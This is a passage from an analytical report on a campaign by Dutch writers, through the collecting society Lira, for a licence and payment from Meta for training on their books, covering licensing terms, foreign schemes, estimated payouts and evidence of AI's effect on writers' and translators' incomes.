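**Permission.** Writers can't give prior permission for a model that already exists, so a deal with Meta would need both a settlement in which they give up their claims over past training and a licence for future models. The organisers consider it unworkable to ask every writer about every use, so "prior permission" presumably means that a writer authorises Lira once and Lira then deals with the companies.

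The parties could agree on a single payment, a yearly fee or a share of revenue. According to Boston College's guide to copyright and AI, Cambridge University Press authors may get a lump sum if a developer uses a book once to build a model, and continuing royalties if the model looks up the book to answer questions. This distinction is sensible because a company can count how often its chatbot retrieves a text, but nobody can reliably say how much of an answer comes from a particular book in the training data.

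**Transparency.** Lira would need a list of titles from Meta, preferably with ISBNs, to match against its own records. Meta would probably resist publishing the list, because competitors would learn what it trains on and authors in other countries could use it in court. It might agree to show the list to Lira or an auditor in confidence. That would be enough to divide the money, but a novelist would want Lira to be free to tell her which of her books were on the list.

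**Purposes and conditions.** The University of Sheffield's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (genAI) and your rights as an academic author* advises authors to check which rights a licence covers, how long it lasts, and whether it is for one company or several. If a licence ends after three years, Meta's model will still have what it learned from the books, so the contract must state whether Meta can go on offering it. If Meta lets anyone download the model, as it did with Llama, thousands of other companies benefit from a single payment, so Lira would have to charge more for such a release or forbid it.

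**Reporting and compliance.** A licence with Meta would need a right to inspect the company's records and a penalty for late or missing data, or the reporting clause would achieve very little. Lira has had this problem with streaming services, which agreed voluntarily in 2015 to pay for the use of screenwriters' work and supply viewing data. According to Stichting Lira's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, the arrangement still did not work properly ten years later. Lira's streaming income fell while the services' revenue rose. It sometimes had to divide the money according to DVD sales because it had no viewing figures, even though the services know exactly who watched what. Negotiators reached a new deal in late 2025, which is also voluntary.

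### How Lira collects and divides money now

Lira collected €28.7 million in 2025, down from €30.8 million the year before.

| Source | Collected in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cable television and streaming | €9.2 million |
| Copying by schools, companies and others | €8.1 million |
| Library loans of printed books | €5.6 million |
| Levy on devices used for private copying | €3.3 million |
| Library loans of e-books | €2.2 million |
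| Other | €0.3 million |

Much of this money comes from statutory payments. Laptop makers, for example, have to pay the private copying levy, which a separate foundation collects before passing the writers' share to Lira. Other Dutch collective management organisations supplied 59% of Lira's income in 2025, and Lira invoiced only 30 users. It has the equivalent of about ten full-time staff. Lira spends less of its effort negotiating with companies that are free to refuse, and it has had the most trouble with those negotiations.

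Lira is better equipped to divide the money. The public supervisor has approved its distribution rules for each type of income. It must start distributing money from other organisations within six months, and money it collects itself within nine months of the end of the year. It then holds several later rounds for authors it missed. In 2025 it distributed €27.9 million. Most of that went directly to 24,792 people, who received an average of about €1,070 each, but the amounts varied widely. Of the nine members of Lira's board, who are mostly writers, two received nothing, four less than €1,000 and one more than €10,000.

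In 2025 Lira deducted 4% of the money for its costs and 7.5% for social, cultural and educational purposes. The 4% was unusually low because Lira wanted to reduce its reserves. For years it took 10%, and it has set the rate for 2026 at 6%, partly because of the expected cost of pursuing AI companies. Writers are therefore already helping to pay for the dispute with Meta through deductions from their library lending and copying payments.

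Lira had 17,699 affiliated authors in 2025 and estimates that it represents more than 85% of the country's professional freelance writers. But its authors have entrusted it with only certain rights. EU rules on collective management require an author's specific, documented consent for each category of rights. Lira's annual report lists seven sets of distribution rules, none for AI. Lira will probably have to amend its standard contract or ask authors to sign a new one. The organisers say they will inform freelancers separately if a future arrangement requires them to join.

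### Who can license which text

Even with an amended contract, Lira could license only what its authors own.

| Text | Usual holder of the copyright | Who could license it for training |
|---|---|---|
| Article by a freelance journalist | The journalist, unless she assigned it | Lira, if she authorises it |
| Article by an employed journalist | The employer | The news publisher |
| Dutch novel or non-fiction book | The author, often with an exclusive licence to the publisher | Lira, possibly together with the publisher |
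| Dutch translation of a foreign book | The translator for the translation, the foreign author for the underlying work | Lira for the translator's share only |

Translations would leave a large gap in the licence. A translator owns the copyright in her Dutch text, but using it also requires the original author's permission. Lira could give Meta the translator's permission for a Dutch edition of an American thriller, but Meta would still need the American author's. Lira has contracts with sister organisations that represent hundreds of thousands of foreign writers, but these contracts help only if the writers have authorised their organisations to license AI training.

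For Dutch books, much depends on the publishing contract. Many contracts give the publisher exclusive rights to exploit the book in certain forms, and older ones do not mention AI. In California, Judge Chhabria found that the right to license training generally stays with the author, but a Dutch publisher could read its own contracts differently. Under Dutch law, a publisher that exploits a work in a way nobody knew about when the parties signed owes the author additional fair compensation. The parties to a 2005 contract very probably did not anticipate language models.

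The simplest way to avoid hundreds of disputes would be to include the publishers and agree on a split. The Dutch already do this with library loans. Stichting Leenrecht's *Jaarverslag 2025* describes how the money goes to Lira for writers, PRO for publishers and Pictoright for visual artists.

Agreeing on how to split the money may take a while. In April 2025 the Dutch press publishers' organisation reached a deal with Google on the use of news articles, and freelance journalists are entitled to a share of the money. Lira signed an agreement with the publishers about that share at the end of the year, but says the two sides still disagree fundamentally about how large it should be.

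### Joining, opting out, or losing the right to refuse

Lira could start with a voluntary licence, which covers only authors who join. This requires no new law and lets everyone else refuse. The main problem is incomplete coverage. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) points out that small and independent creators often don't know about such schemes or have no time to join. Those outside the scheme can still sue a developer that pays for the licence. A survey of EU member states cited in the post found that such licences were still rare. AI companies, by contrast, signed more than 79 individual deals worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025. Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, sees the European opt-out as one cause of the trend towards individual deals.

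An extended collective licence would solve much of the coverage problem. Lira would negotiate for its members, and the law would extend the agreement to similar authors who never joined, unless they opted out. The Nordic countries have used this method for decades. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows it if the organisation is sufficiently representative, treats non-members equally, publicises the licence and lets authors withdraw at any time. Lira already has a similar, smaller arrangement with the KB, the Dutch national library, which pays a yearly fee for freelancers' contributions to the old newspapers and magazines on its websites. Freelancers can opt out.

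The directive allows such an extension only for use within the member state's territory. If Meta continues training in the United States, a Dutch extended licence would not authorise the training itself. Lira's members could still give Meta a worldwide licence by contract, but that licence would not cover non-members.

A statutory payment would go further, because the law would permit training on everyone's texts and require the companies to pay. Authors would give up the right to refuse in exchange for a right to payment, roughly as they do when a library lends out their books. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, a post about a Dutch language model, argues for a version that takes a share of the revenue from every commercial model trained on publicly available information. Its argument is that a voluntary licence covers only companies willing to sign, and the companies with the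 most revenue are the least willing. A levy could also pay people without bargaining power, including the many writers whose work is in the data but who would never get a deal of their own.

According to the other Wolters Kluwer post, this would probably fail the three-step test. A licence for practically every text is hard to describe as a "special case", and fair payment may not make up for taking away an author's power to refuse. If lawmakers made the scheme narrow enough to pass the test, it might not protect developers against claims over a model's output. Both posts have a point. A levy would probably collect more money from the large companies, but it would take away authors' power to refuse, which is one of the five things the writers demonstrated for.

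### Licences in Britain, Germany and Norway

The British scheme is closest to the Dutch plan. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) developed a voluntary licence with the organisations representing publishers and authors. It covers training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and systems that look up texts when answering. The Express Tribune's *With a collective licence, UK authors get a slice* (2025) reports that 81% of British writers surveyed supported a collective licence with payment and transparency.

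In April 2025, the organisations said the licence would be available by the end of that year. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in March 2026 they were only starting to ask publishers to opt in, and that the CLA had begun "early discussions" with AI companies. The law firm Wiggin noted that the organisations still had to implement the framework with developers. A CLA representative told a UK parliamentary committee that direct deals tended to be between larger developers and larger publishers. The licence has no public price and no known large customer.

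Tom West, who runs the British publishers' organisation, expects big AI companies to buy the licence because websites are increasingly blocking crawlers, the companies want to avoid lawsuits, and they will notice that they need new human writing as the web fills up with machine-made text. The wish to avoid lawsuits seems the strongest reason. CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* promises to cover customers against infringement claims by third parties, which partly makes up for the incomplete catalogue. Lira could hardly offer Meta the same. It aims to hold reserves of about one and a half times its yearly costs, or some €3.3 million, which one serious copyright case could use up.

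In Germany, the authors' and publishers' organisation VG WORT chose an easier market by licensing only companies' internal use of texts with AI, for instance when an employee puts a trade article into a chatbot. In *Update KI*, written when he ran VG WORT, Staats explains that the licence excludes providers of public services such as ChatGPT. VG WORT obtained the rights by amending its contract with authors and publishers, who could object until the end of November 2024. Lira could copy this procedure, though Dutch writers may be warier of a licence for Meta than German writers were of one for internal company use.

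VG WORT sells its AI licence together with an older licence for companies and does not report the AI income separately. Its *Geschäftsbericht 2025* puts the income from both at €1.71 million, up from €1.42 million the year before. VG WORT's total income was €150.62 million. Even if AI accounts for the whole increase, it brought in less than €300,000 for an organisation with about 359,000 authors. Constanze Semmelmann, the new managing director, said in VG WORT's *Dr Constanze Semmelmann becomes New Managing Director as of 1 July 2026* (2026) that nobody will have to assign AI rights, and that some pioneering work will produce benefits only "the day after tomorrow".

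Norway's National Library has already paid rightholders 45 million kroner (roughly €4 million) for historical newspapers it used to develop a Norwegian language model, according to MBL's *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026). The library made the agreement with MBL, the association of Norwegian media companies. Kopinor, the Norwegian counterpart of Lira and the Dutch publishers' organisation combined, included the money in a record payout of 263 million kroner in September, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*.

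This shows that a small language community can organise and pay for such a licence. But the buyer was a public institution that had a duty to preserve Norwegian culture, wanted to pay and already had the texts.

### GPT-NL and the Dutch newspapers

In the Netherlands, the research organisation TNO is building a Dutch language model, GPT-NL, with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions. GPT-NL uses only public data, openly licensed texts and material that rightholders have agreed to supply. In July 2025 the members of NDP Nieuwsmedia agreed to contribute articles from more than thirty news titles. According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), they supplied over 20 billion tokens, which were expected to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text. The complete training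 set has about 540 billion tokens, according to a presentation by GPT-NL (2026), so the news articles make up less than 4% of it.

The contract covers several subjects on the campaign's list. TNO added technical measures to prevent users from extracting articles. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) describes a Content Board in which suppliers can take part, uniform rules published online, and a way for suppliers to withdraw. TNO first wanted to let suppliers leave at any time, but retraining the model for each departure proved unrealistic. Now, if a supplier withdraws, TNO either blocks the supplier's content from the model's answers or keeps paying the supplier until a new version replaces the model. A contract between Lira and Meta could use the same arrangement.

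The payment terms are less attractive. The publishers received nothing in advance and share 50% of the licence revenue. If GPT-NL earned a hypothetical €1 million a year, the rightholders would share €500,000, or less than €17,000 for each of the thirty newspaper titles even if no other supplier received anything. The actual revenue may be very small. On four Dutch-language tests, GPT-NL did worse than Apertus, a smaller Swiss model that trains on the open web but removes the pages of owners who object. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL did barely better than random guessing. The first part of Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* attributes the poor results to the decision to use only licensed and public data, but says that the two models differ in other ways and that the figures are provisional. TNO says that its model is better than older ones at some tasks, such as summarising.

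The Auteursbond has said it does not know whether or how the journalists who wrote the articles will be paid, according to Wolters Kluwer. Newspapers can keep the money for their employees' articles unless a labour agreement provides otherwise. Freelancers have a better claim, and Lira may have to pursue it against the publishers as well as Meta.

Large publishers continue to organise separately. Two weeks after the protest, DPG Media joined Mediahuis in SPUR, an international coalition for standards on how AI companies use news (de Goeij, 2026, *Na Mediahuis treedt ook DPG Media toe tot de SPUR-coalitie*). SPUR will not sell licences or set prices, so the two companies can still make their own deals. If they do, Lira's package for Meta would lack most Dutch newspaper articles.

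### What companies have paid for books

The best-known sum is the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which covers about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees and other costs. Authors and publishers share the money, usually equally for ordinary trade books. This figure may be a poor guide to what a Dutch licence would pay, because Anthropic was settling claims over its pirated library, not buying a licence, and American statutory damages could have cost it far more. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files and did not get permission for future training. The settlement also covers only books registered in time with the U.S. Copyright Office, which excludes nearly everything published only in Dutch.

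In 2024 HarperCollins made a deal that let an AI company train on selected non-fiction books for three years if their authors agreed. According to the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, the company would pay $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. An author who accepted would get $2,500, or about $830 a year. This is better evidence of a market price, but only for a small number of English-language books that the buyer wanted, so applying it to every book in Dutch would be a mistake.

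Meta's plans suggest a lower price. If it had spent the full $100 million it once considered for licences on a collection the size of Books3, it would have paid a little over $500 per book.

### Why one book is worth almost nothing and a library a great deal

Meta's lawyers argued in *Kadrey v. Meta* that the plaintiffs' books had practically no value as training data. Their expert calculated that adding a single book changed Llama's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which is no different from noise. A Meta product director wrote in an internal email that LibGen was essential for reaching state-of-the-art results. Both claims can be true, because the expert measured the effect of one book and the director was describing a whole collection.

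Suppose ten books explain how a Frisian sailing race works, a model can learn this from any one of them, and the knowledge is worth €1,000 to the company. Removing any one book costs the company nothing, because nine remain, so the books' marginal values add up to zero. But if all ten authors withdraw, the company loses €1,000. If each author negotiates alone, the company can truthfully say that it does not need her book. Together they can ask for up to €1,000. Economists can divide such a sum using the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Here a book adds €1,000 only when it comes first, which happens in a tenth of the orders, so each author gets €100.

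This is a better argument for a collective licence than the cost of paperwork, because software could reduce the paperwork but not the difference in bargaining power. It doesn't establish how much the whole collection is worth, though, and Dutch books may be worth less than the writers hope. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. If an average Dutch book has 150,000 tokens, 30,000 books would provide 4.5 billion, or 0.03% of the total. They would matter much more for the model's Dutch. Meta said that just over 5% of the Llama 3 data was in languages other than English, spread over more than thirty of them. If Dutch had an average share, it would have about 25 billion tokens, and the books would add almost a fifth to that. Meta would pay much for them only if it cared a good deal about the quality of the model's Dutch.

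The only direct test for a small language comes from Norway. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2025), de la Rosa and colleagues trained Norwegian models with and without protected texts. Adding newspapers and books tended to improve the results, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse. Many of the tests measure knowledge more than style, so the result does not settle the value of novels. But a buyer could use it to argue for paying more for non-fiction and journalism, which would divide the groups that protested together at the Jollemanhof.

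### What a Dutch author might get

The following calculation uses invented figures. Suppose Meta pays €5 million, Lira takes 10% for its costs, and the rest goes equally to 30,000 titles:

€5,000,000 − €500,000 = €4,500,000, and €4,500,000 ÷ 30,000 = **€150 per title**.

The result changes a lot with the fee and the number of titles, and hardly at all with Lira's deductions.

| Fee | Deductions | Titles | Per title |
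|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | 10% | 30,000 | €150 |
| €5 million | 13.5%, Lira's total for 2026 | 30,000 | €144 |
| €5 million | 10% | 100,000 | €45 |
| €1 million | 10% | 30,000 | €30 |
| €25 million | 10% | 30,000 | €750 |
| €100 million | 10% | 30,000 | €3,000 |

If publishers take half, the author's €150 becomes €75. Journalists would get far less per piece. If Lira divided the money by length, a 100,000-word book would count as much as 125 articles of 800 words, and each article would earn €1.20.

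To match the Anthropic settlement's $3,100 per title for 30,000 titles, Meta would have to pay about €90 million, assuming an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. Matching the HarperCollins offer would take about €145 million, five times what Lira collects in a year from all sources. The "100 million or so" that Jensma mentioned lies between these amounts. Meta might conceivably pay that much once to settle piracy claims if it feared an unfavourable ruling, but not as a normal price for Dutch texts. The Norwegian payment of roughly €4 million was for newspapers, but it is probably a more realistic guide to what a collection in a small language can earn.

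Meta could also buy and scan the books itself, which limits what it would pay for a licence. At €20 each, 30,000 books would cost €600,000 plus the scanning. A licence is therefore worth much more to Meta if Dutch authors and publishers systematically reserve their rights first. Otherwise Lira would mostly be selling a settlement of past claims and some legal certainty.

### Small sums, refusals and small developers

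Many writers will find €150 insulting, and a few hundred euros can't replace a translator's lost commissions. The organisers could answer that Lira's other payments are also small individually but add up. If Lira divided €4.5 million from Meta among the 24,792 people it paid in 2025, each would get about €180 on average, adding 17% to their present average payment. If OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft each paid the same as Meta, the average would be around €900. Lira could add the money to existing payments, so transfer costs need not use up small amounts. This answer is fair, but it depends on all five companies signing, and most of the money would come from companies the writers have not yet challenged.

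Some authors do not want AI companies to use their work at any price. A voluntary licence lets them refuse use in future models, and so does an extended licence if they know they can opt out. Neither protects them much in practice, because a model trained on their colleagues' novels can compete with their own just as well. They may also feel that Lira is approving something they reject by selling a licence. Lira can reply that without a licence the companies will keep using the texts without paying. But it should keep refusal simple and free, and leave the objectors' books out when it negotiates the price.

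By focusing on Meta, the campaign understates how serious a problem the cost would be for small developers. GPT-NL started with a total budget of €13.5 million, so a €5 million fee would have taken 37% of it, while Meta would barely notice that amount. According to Wolters Kluwer, Senftleben has warned that charging developers before they earn anything could hold back innovation.

Lira could base the fee on revenue, with a low minimum and an exemption for research. Small companies would then pay little at first and more if they succeeded. The newspapers accepted a share of revenue from GPT-NL and may end up with almost nothing, but they took that risk with a public project they wanted to support. Lira would do better to insist on a fixed sum from Meta, because Meta gives away much of its AI in WhatsApp and Instagram and could easily report earning very little from it.

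## Is generative AI costing writers, journalists and translators work?

Dutch translators, subtitlers and copywriters are probably already losing some work to generative AI. The evidence is much weaker for novelists and journalists, and the Dutch evidence for all these groups is mostly self-reported. The organisers warn that ever more writers will disappear without a good arrangement. Their warning combines two causes, competition from AI and the use of writers' texts to train it, and a licence would do little about the competition.

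### Incomes before and after ChatGPT

Most Dutch writers earned little from writing long before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In 2019 KVB Boekwerk, the book trade's research platform, found only 55 Dutch authors who earned a modal income, the usual Dutch benchmark for an ordinary wage, from royalties. Another 60 earned between the minimum wage and that level, according to Wynia's Week's *Waarom de Boekenweek het raarste feestje van het jaar is*. Many authors also have income from library payments, grants, lectures or another job.

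Book translators do no better. A later KVB Boekwerk study found that 80% of them earn the minimum wage or less for a full working week, according to Auteursbond's *Good remuneration for translators is dire need!* (2025). Their pay was already low in 2010, when full-time translators working under the standard contract had a median income of just over €24,000, according to a review in the translation journal *Filter. Tijdschrift over Vertalen. Jaargang 22*. The review assumed that grants put this group ahead of their colleagues.

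*Factsheet Monitor Freelancers en Media 2023* (Vinken and Mariën, 2023) surveyed 790 freelance journalists, writers and photographers for the NVJ and the Auteursbond. Their median taxable income was €27,000 in 2022, up from €20,500 in 2015–2018. They worked about 34 hours a week and were paid for 22. Rates had barely moved in ten years, so after inflation the average hourly rate in 2023 was 17% below its 2014 level and the rate per word 9% below.

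*NVJ Arbeidsmarktmonitor 2024* (Kivits, 2024), the journalists' union's labour market study, found that freelance journalists earned on average 23% more in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, than in 2022. Part of the increase came from work outside journalism, and half of the freelancers still had a taxable income below €30,000. One early year doesn't prove much, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse in freelance work.

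Writers' incomes are also under pressure for reasons unrelated to AI. Authors and translators often receive only a few cents when someone listens to their audiobook, according to a survey of nearly 700 authors for the Auteursbond and Lira that Cultuurpers published in September 2026. The Letterenfonds, the Dutch fund for literature, reported that the book market shrank in every genre in 2025 and that this affects writers' and translators' earnings. Attributing a fall in income to AI therefore requires separating its effect from these other causes.

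There is no sign yet of writers leaving the profession in large numbers. Stichting Lira had about 600 more affiliated authors in 2025 than a year earlier, and its board called the sector "resilient" in its annual report. This is weak evidence, because a novelist who gives up writing still has reason to stay with Lira and collect library payments for her old books.

### What Dutch freelancers report

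The best Dutch source on AI and creative work is *De impact van generatieve AI op werk en inkomen* (Struijke, 2025), a survey from September 2025 based on 713 responses from people in culture and the creative industries, 613 of them self-employed. The self-employed respondents answered questions about how generative AI had affected their assignments and income over the previous twelve months.

| Reported effect of generative AI | Assignments | Income |
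|---|---|---|
| Fell a lot | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Fell a little | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| No effect | 44.2% | 46.7% |
| Rose | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Don't know | 35.2% | 33.0% |

Nearly one in five therefore reported a loss, and their median estimate was 10% to 25% of their income. Spread over all 613, the average loss is very roughly 2% to 4%. That is noticeable for people who earn so little, but much less than the language of the protest suggests.

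Of the same freelancers, 65% expected AI to reduce employment in their occupation or sector within five years, more than three times the share who had noticed fewer assignments.

These percentages should not be applied to all Dutch writers. The Creatieve Coalitie, an umbrella body for creative workers' organisations, distributed the questionnaire through its members' newsletters and social media, and people chose whether to respond. Members of the Auteursbond, which was on the steering group, responded in especially large numbers. People who were angry about AI were probably more likely to take part. But the survey may also have missed some of the worst cases, because only 95 respondents were under 35 and people who had already left the profession were unlikely to receive the newsletters.

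The large "don't know" group seems to me the most honest part of the table.

 A translator whose client stops calling rarely learns whether the client switched to AI, found somebody cheaper or ran out of money.

### Translators and subtitlers

A third of the 81 translators in Struijke's survey reported fewer assignments because of AI, and about as many reported a lower income. Even in a random sample of that size, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, got a similar result in January 2024, when 36% of the translators it surveyed said they had already lost work to generative AI. Subtitlers seem to have suffered more than other translators. In Struijke's survey, 91% of the translators expect less employment within five years.

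The number of assignments understates the problem, because agencies increasingly ask translators to correct a machine translation (post-editing) instead of translating the text themselves. Esther Daams, who chairs the Auteursbond's section for subtitlers, said in Lira's annual report that some agencies pay half the normal rate for this. An editor told Struijke that checking AI text takes as long as doing the job herself. Where that is true, a translator paid half the rate earns half as much per hour, even if the number of assignments stays the same.

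Much less is known about books. The Auteursbond says that publishers increasingly use machine translation and then hire people to correct it, but it gives no names or numbers in its press release. The best-known Dutch case is Veen Bosch & Keuning, the country's largest publisher, which confirmed in November 2024 that it was testing AI translation on fewer than ten commercial novels. The novels were being translated from Dutch into English, and nobody had bought their English rights. Most would probably not have been translated into English without AI, so the trial provides little evidence about translators who work into Dutch.

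Literary translators also lose work when readers buy the original instead of a translation, as when a Dutch teenager reads an American romance in English. Cultuurpers' *Research confirms vulnerable position of literary translators in the Netherlands and Flanders* (2025) lists AI, the dominance of English and rising sales of foreign-language books as causes of translators' weak position.

The strongest evidence of measured loss comes from the United States. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared nearly 700 local labour markets and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster. They estimated that without this uptake, the country would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so translators were losing work to machine translation well before the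 accusations that Meta trained a chatbot on pirated novels.

### Novelists and their side jobs

No comparable measurement exists for Dutch novelists, and the most relevant survey is British. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 51% of published novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 39% said it had already reduced their income. A much larger share, 85%, expected it to reduce their future income.

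The 39% figure reflects more than lost book sales. The University of Cambridge cites the loss of other work that supports novel writing as an example of how AI had reduced incomes. Writers in Struijke's survey also reported less demand for advertising copy. A composer told her that the jobs disappearing fastest were karaoke tracks and corporate films, which bring little prestige but pay the bills.

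Data on online freelance work support these reports. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed freelancers on the platform Upwork after ChatGPT's release. In the occupations most exposed to it, such as proofreading and copy-editing, freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less than those in less exposed occupations. These were early effects on an international platform, and current models are far more capable.

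Taking the other paid work that supports them is probably the most plausible way AI could make Dutch novelists disappear. A writer who finances each novel with two days a week of copywriting may have to stop writing novels when that work disappears, even if nobody buys a machine-made novel.

### Which texts readers prefer

Whether AI will also compete with the novels themselves depends partly on readers. In an experiment that Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon published in October 2025, graduates of leading writing programmes and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of fifty award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

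When the researchers only gave the models instructions and examples, readers with literary training strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, the readers with literary training favoured the AI passages, by a wide margin for resemblance to the author's style and a smaller one for quality. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

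The result is bad news for writers with a recognisable style, but it has limits. The passages were 450 words long, much shorter than a novel, and the human writers were imitating other authors, which few novelists do for a living. All the texts were in English. Many Dutch authors have written only two or three books, which gives a developer less text to train on.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in 2024 that people without special knowledge of poetry could not reliably distinguish ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets, and rated ChatGPT's poems higher. But they rated a poem lower when told it was by AI. Clear labels might therefore protect human authors somewhat, as long as publishers and online shops use them honestly.

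### Journalists

The Dutch labour market for journalists has weakened, but AI is only one of several possible reasons. In the third quarter of 2024, employers advertised 33% fewer editorial jobs than a year earlier, and 7% of journalists were looking for work, twice the national unemployment rate. Kivits described the decline mainly as a return to normal from an unusual shortage of journalists just after the pandemic. He expected cuts to public broadcasting and stricter tax rules for freelancers to cause further trouble, and wrote that the effects of AI were still hard to foresee.

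Kivits (2026) reported in *Na een stabiele periode weer meer journalisten in de ww* that more journalists claimed unemployment benefit in the first half of 2026, after a stable half-year. The labour market as a whole showed the same trend. If AI were hitting journalists especially hard, their figures would probably be worse than everyone else's.

The number of freelancers is also falling for reasons other than AI. It fell by 62,000 across all Dutch occupations in 2025, according to Dutch News' *Fewer freelancers in Dutch jobs market, as tax office gets tough* (2026). The tax authorities had begun to act against employers who hire freelancers for what are really staff jobs. The employment agency UWV says that most of those who stopped freelancing became employees, though some left the labour market, and that the shift was relatively strong in culture. A reporter who moves from freelance work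 to a staff contract at the same newspaper leaves both the freelance statistics and the group that Lira's licence would pay, but she still has work.

Journalists themselves tend not to blame AI. Those who look for another job most often do so because of a persistently high workload (Kivits, 2026, *Werkdruk drijft journalisten weg, salaris trekt ze aan*). Most journalists also say that AI does not affect their mental wellbeing, but when Kivits asked further, he heard about guilt, frustration and pressure to keep up (2026, *AI raakt journalisten meer dan ze zelf zeggen*). Freelancers may be more exposed than staff. A Flemish report on AI and employment, published by journalist.be (2025), lists them among its risk groups, along with sub-editors, layout staff and beginners.

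AI may do more damage by keeping readers away from news sites. Ad Valvas' *Education media also want protection against AI* says that Dutch education media, like other news sites, are losing readers to AI. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15% when it did not. Google shows summaries more often for questions with a short answer, so part of the difference would exist even without them.

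When a publication loses readers, it earns less from advertising and gains fewer new subscribers, and an editor who has to save money can cut freelance commissions more easily than staff. Freelancers are plausibly losing commissions this way, but no Dutch figures show how many.

### AI as a help, and De Jong's advice to profit from it

Many writers find AI useful. Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025) describes a survey of 1,481 working writers, 61% of whom used AI tools. The users thought the tools made them 31% more productive on average. Only 7% of respondents had published AI-generated text, so most users seem to rely on AI for other parts of the job. The heaviest users were writers of "thought leadership", texts that present an executive or a company as an expert, followed by public relations staff, while novelists were much warier of AI.

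Working faster does not necessarily raise a writer's income. If every copywriter works 31% faster and clients want the same amount of text, they need about 24% fewer hours of copywriting. Writers gain only if clients order more text or keep paying the same price per text. In Struijke's survey, about 43% of respondents used generative AI at least weekly, yet fewer than 3% of the self-employed said it had raised their income. Employees were more positive, probably because they keep their salary when a task takes less time.

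The writer and journalist Stan de Jong goes further and thinks authors should stop complaining and profit. In April 2025 he found two of his non-fiction books on a list of titles in LibGen. De Jong (2025) argues in *Auteursrecht geschonden door Zuckerberg?* that he could lawfully read everything by the novelist Maarten 't Hart and then write a novel in the same style, and that an AI model does much the same. He finds the outrage somewhat hypocritical, because the creative sector uses AI everywhere and a friend finished a book faster with ChatGPT. He expects publishing contracts to include terms on AI, which would give poor authors extra income.

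De Jong is right that imitating a style is lawful and that many critics use the technology. But a person who uses a chatbot can reasonably want payment for the texts it was trained on, just as a musician with a Spotify account can want higher royalties. The comparison with a human reader also leaves out scale, the point on which the two Californian judges disagreed.

His conclusion is closer to the campaign's than his tone suggests. He accepts that Meta was wrong to use LibGen, and authors can earn the extra income he recommends only if somebody makes the AI companies pay, which is what the organisers are trying to do. If Meta can take books from a pirate library, or buy one copy and scan it, no contract between an author and a publisher will produce that money.

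### Would a licence reduce the competition?

Settling the dispute over training would not reverse most of the losses that people report. A subtitling agency that uses machine translation would continue to do so even if Meta removed every pirated Dutch novel from its training data, and it may not use a Meta product at all. The same is true of a company that uses a chatbot to write its brochures. AI answers to questions about the news often draw on articles that the system looks up at that moment, so an agreement limited to training would not bring back the readers that news sites have lost to those answers.

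A licence could even make the competition slightly stronger, because it would give Meta lawful access to more and better Dutch text. The fee would hardly make AI more expensive to use, since €5 million spread over ten million Dutch users is 50 cents each. That would not persuade anyone to hire a translator again.

The main exception is the imitation of individual authors, where the use of particular texts does seem to cause the competition. In Chakrabarty's experiment, trained readers preferred the AI passages only after the researchers had tuned the model on one author's books. A licence could forbid Meta to tune models this way or to offer such tuning as a service, and the organisers' demand for agreed purposes and conditions leaves room for such a clause. The clause would protect authors with a well-known style more than translators or reporters, and it could not stop other people from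 tuning a downloaded copy of Llama.

The money would not keep many people in the profession either. A freelancer who earned the 2022 median of €27,000 and lost 10% to 25% of it would lose €2,700 to €6,750 a year. The average payment of €180 in the earlier example would replace between 3% and 7% of that loss. If Meta and four other companies each paid that amount, the total would replace between 13% and 33%, which might be enough to keep someone who was unsure about quitting.

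The organisers may be right that more writers will disappear, but they have not shown that their arrangement would prevent it. Their better argument is that Meta should pay for what it uses, which holds even for a novelist whose income has not fallen. People who lose their work need different help. The Creatieve Coalitie has proposed a transition fund that would pay for retraining or courses in AI skills, and a third of the respondents in Struijke's survey said they would use it. Most of those wanted to learn to work with AI, but 16% of the translators said they would use the money to train for another profession.

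## What could bring Meta to an agreement?

Meta will probably sign a licence with Lira only if refusing becomes riskier or more expensive than paying. Protests in London and Australia have not led to a payment. Meta has paid rightholders when it wanted current news for its chatbot and when a law required it to seek permission for what its users post. Dutch books fit neither case, so the organisers depend on a court or a legislature to make refusing riskier or more expensive.

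### Meta's reasons for not paying

Meta's public position is that it does not need writers' permission. In the BBC article *'We need to speak up'* (spring 2025), a Meta spokesperson called fair use of copyrighted material "vital" to the company's AI. Fair use is an argument for American courts and does not help Meta under Dutch law.

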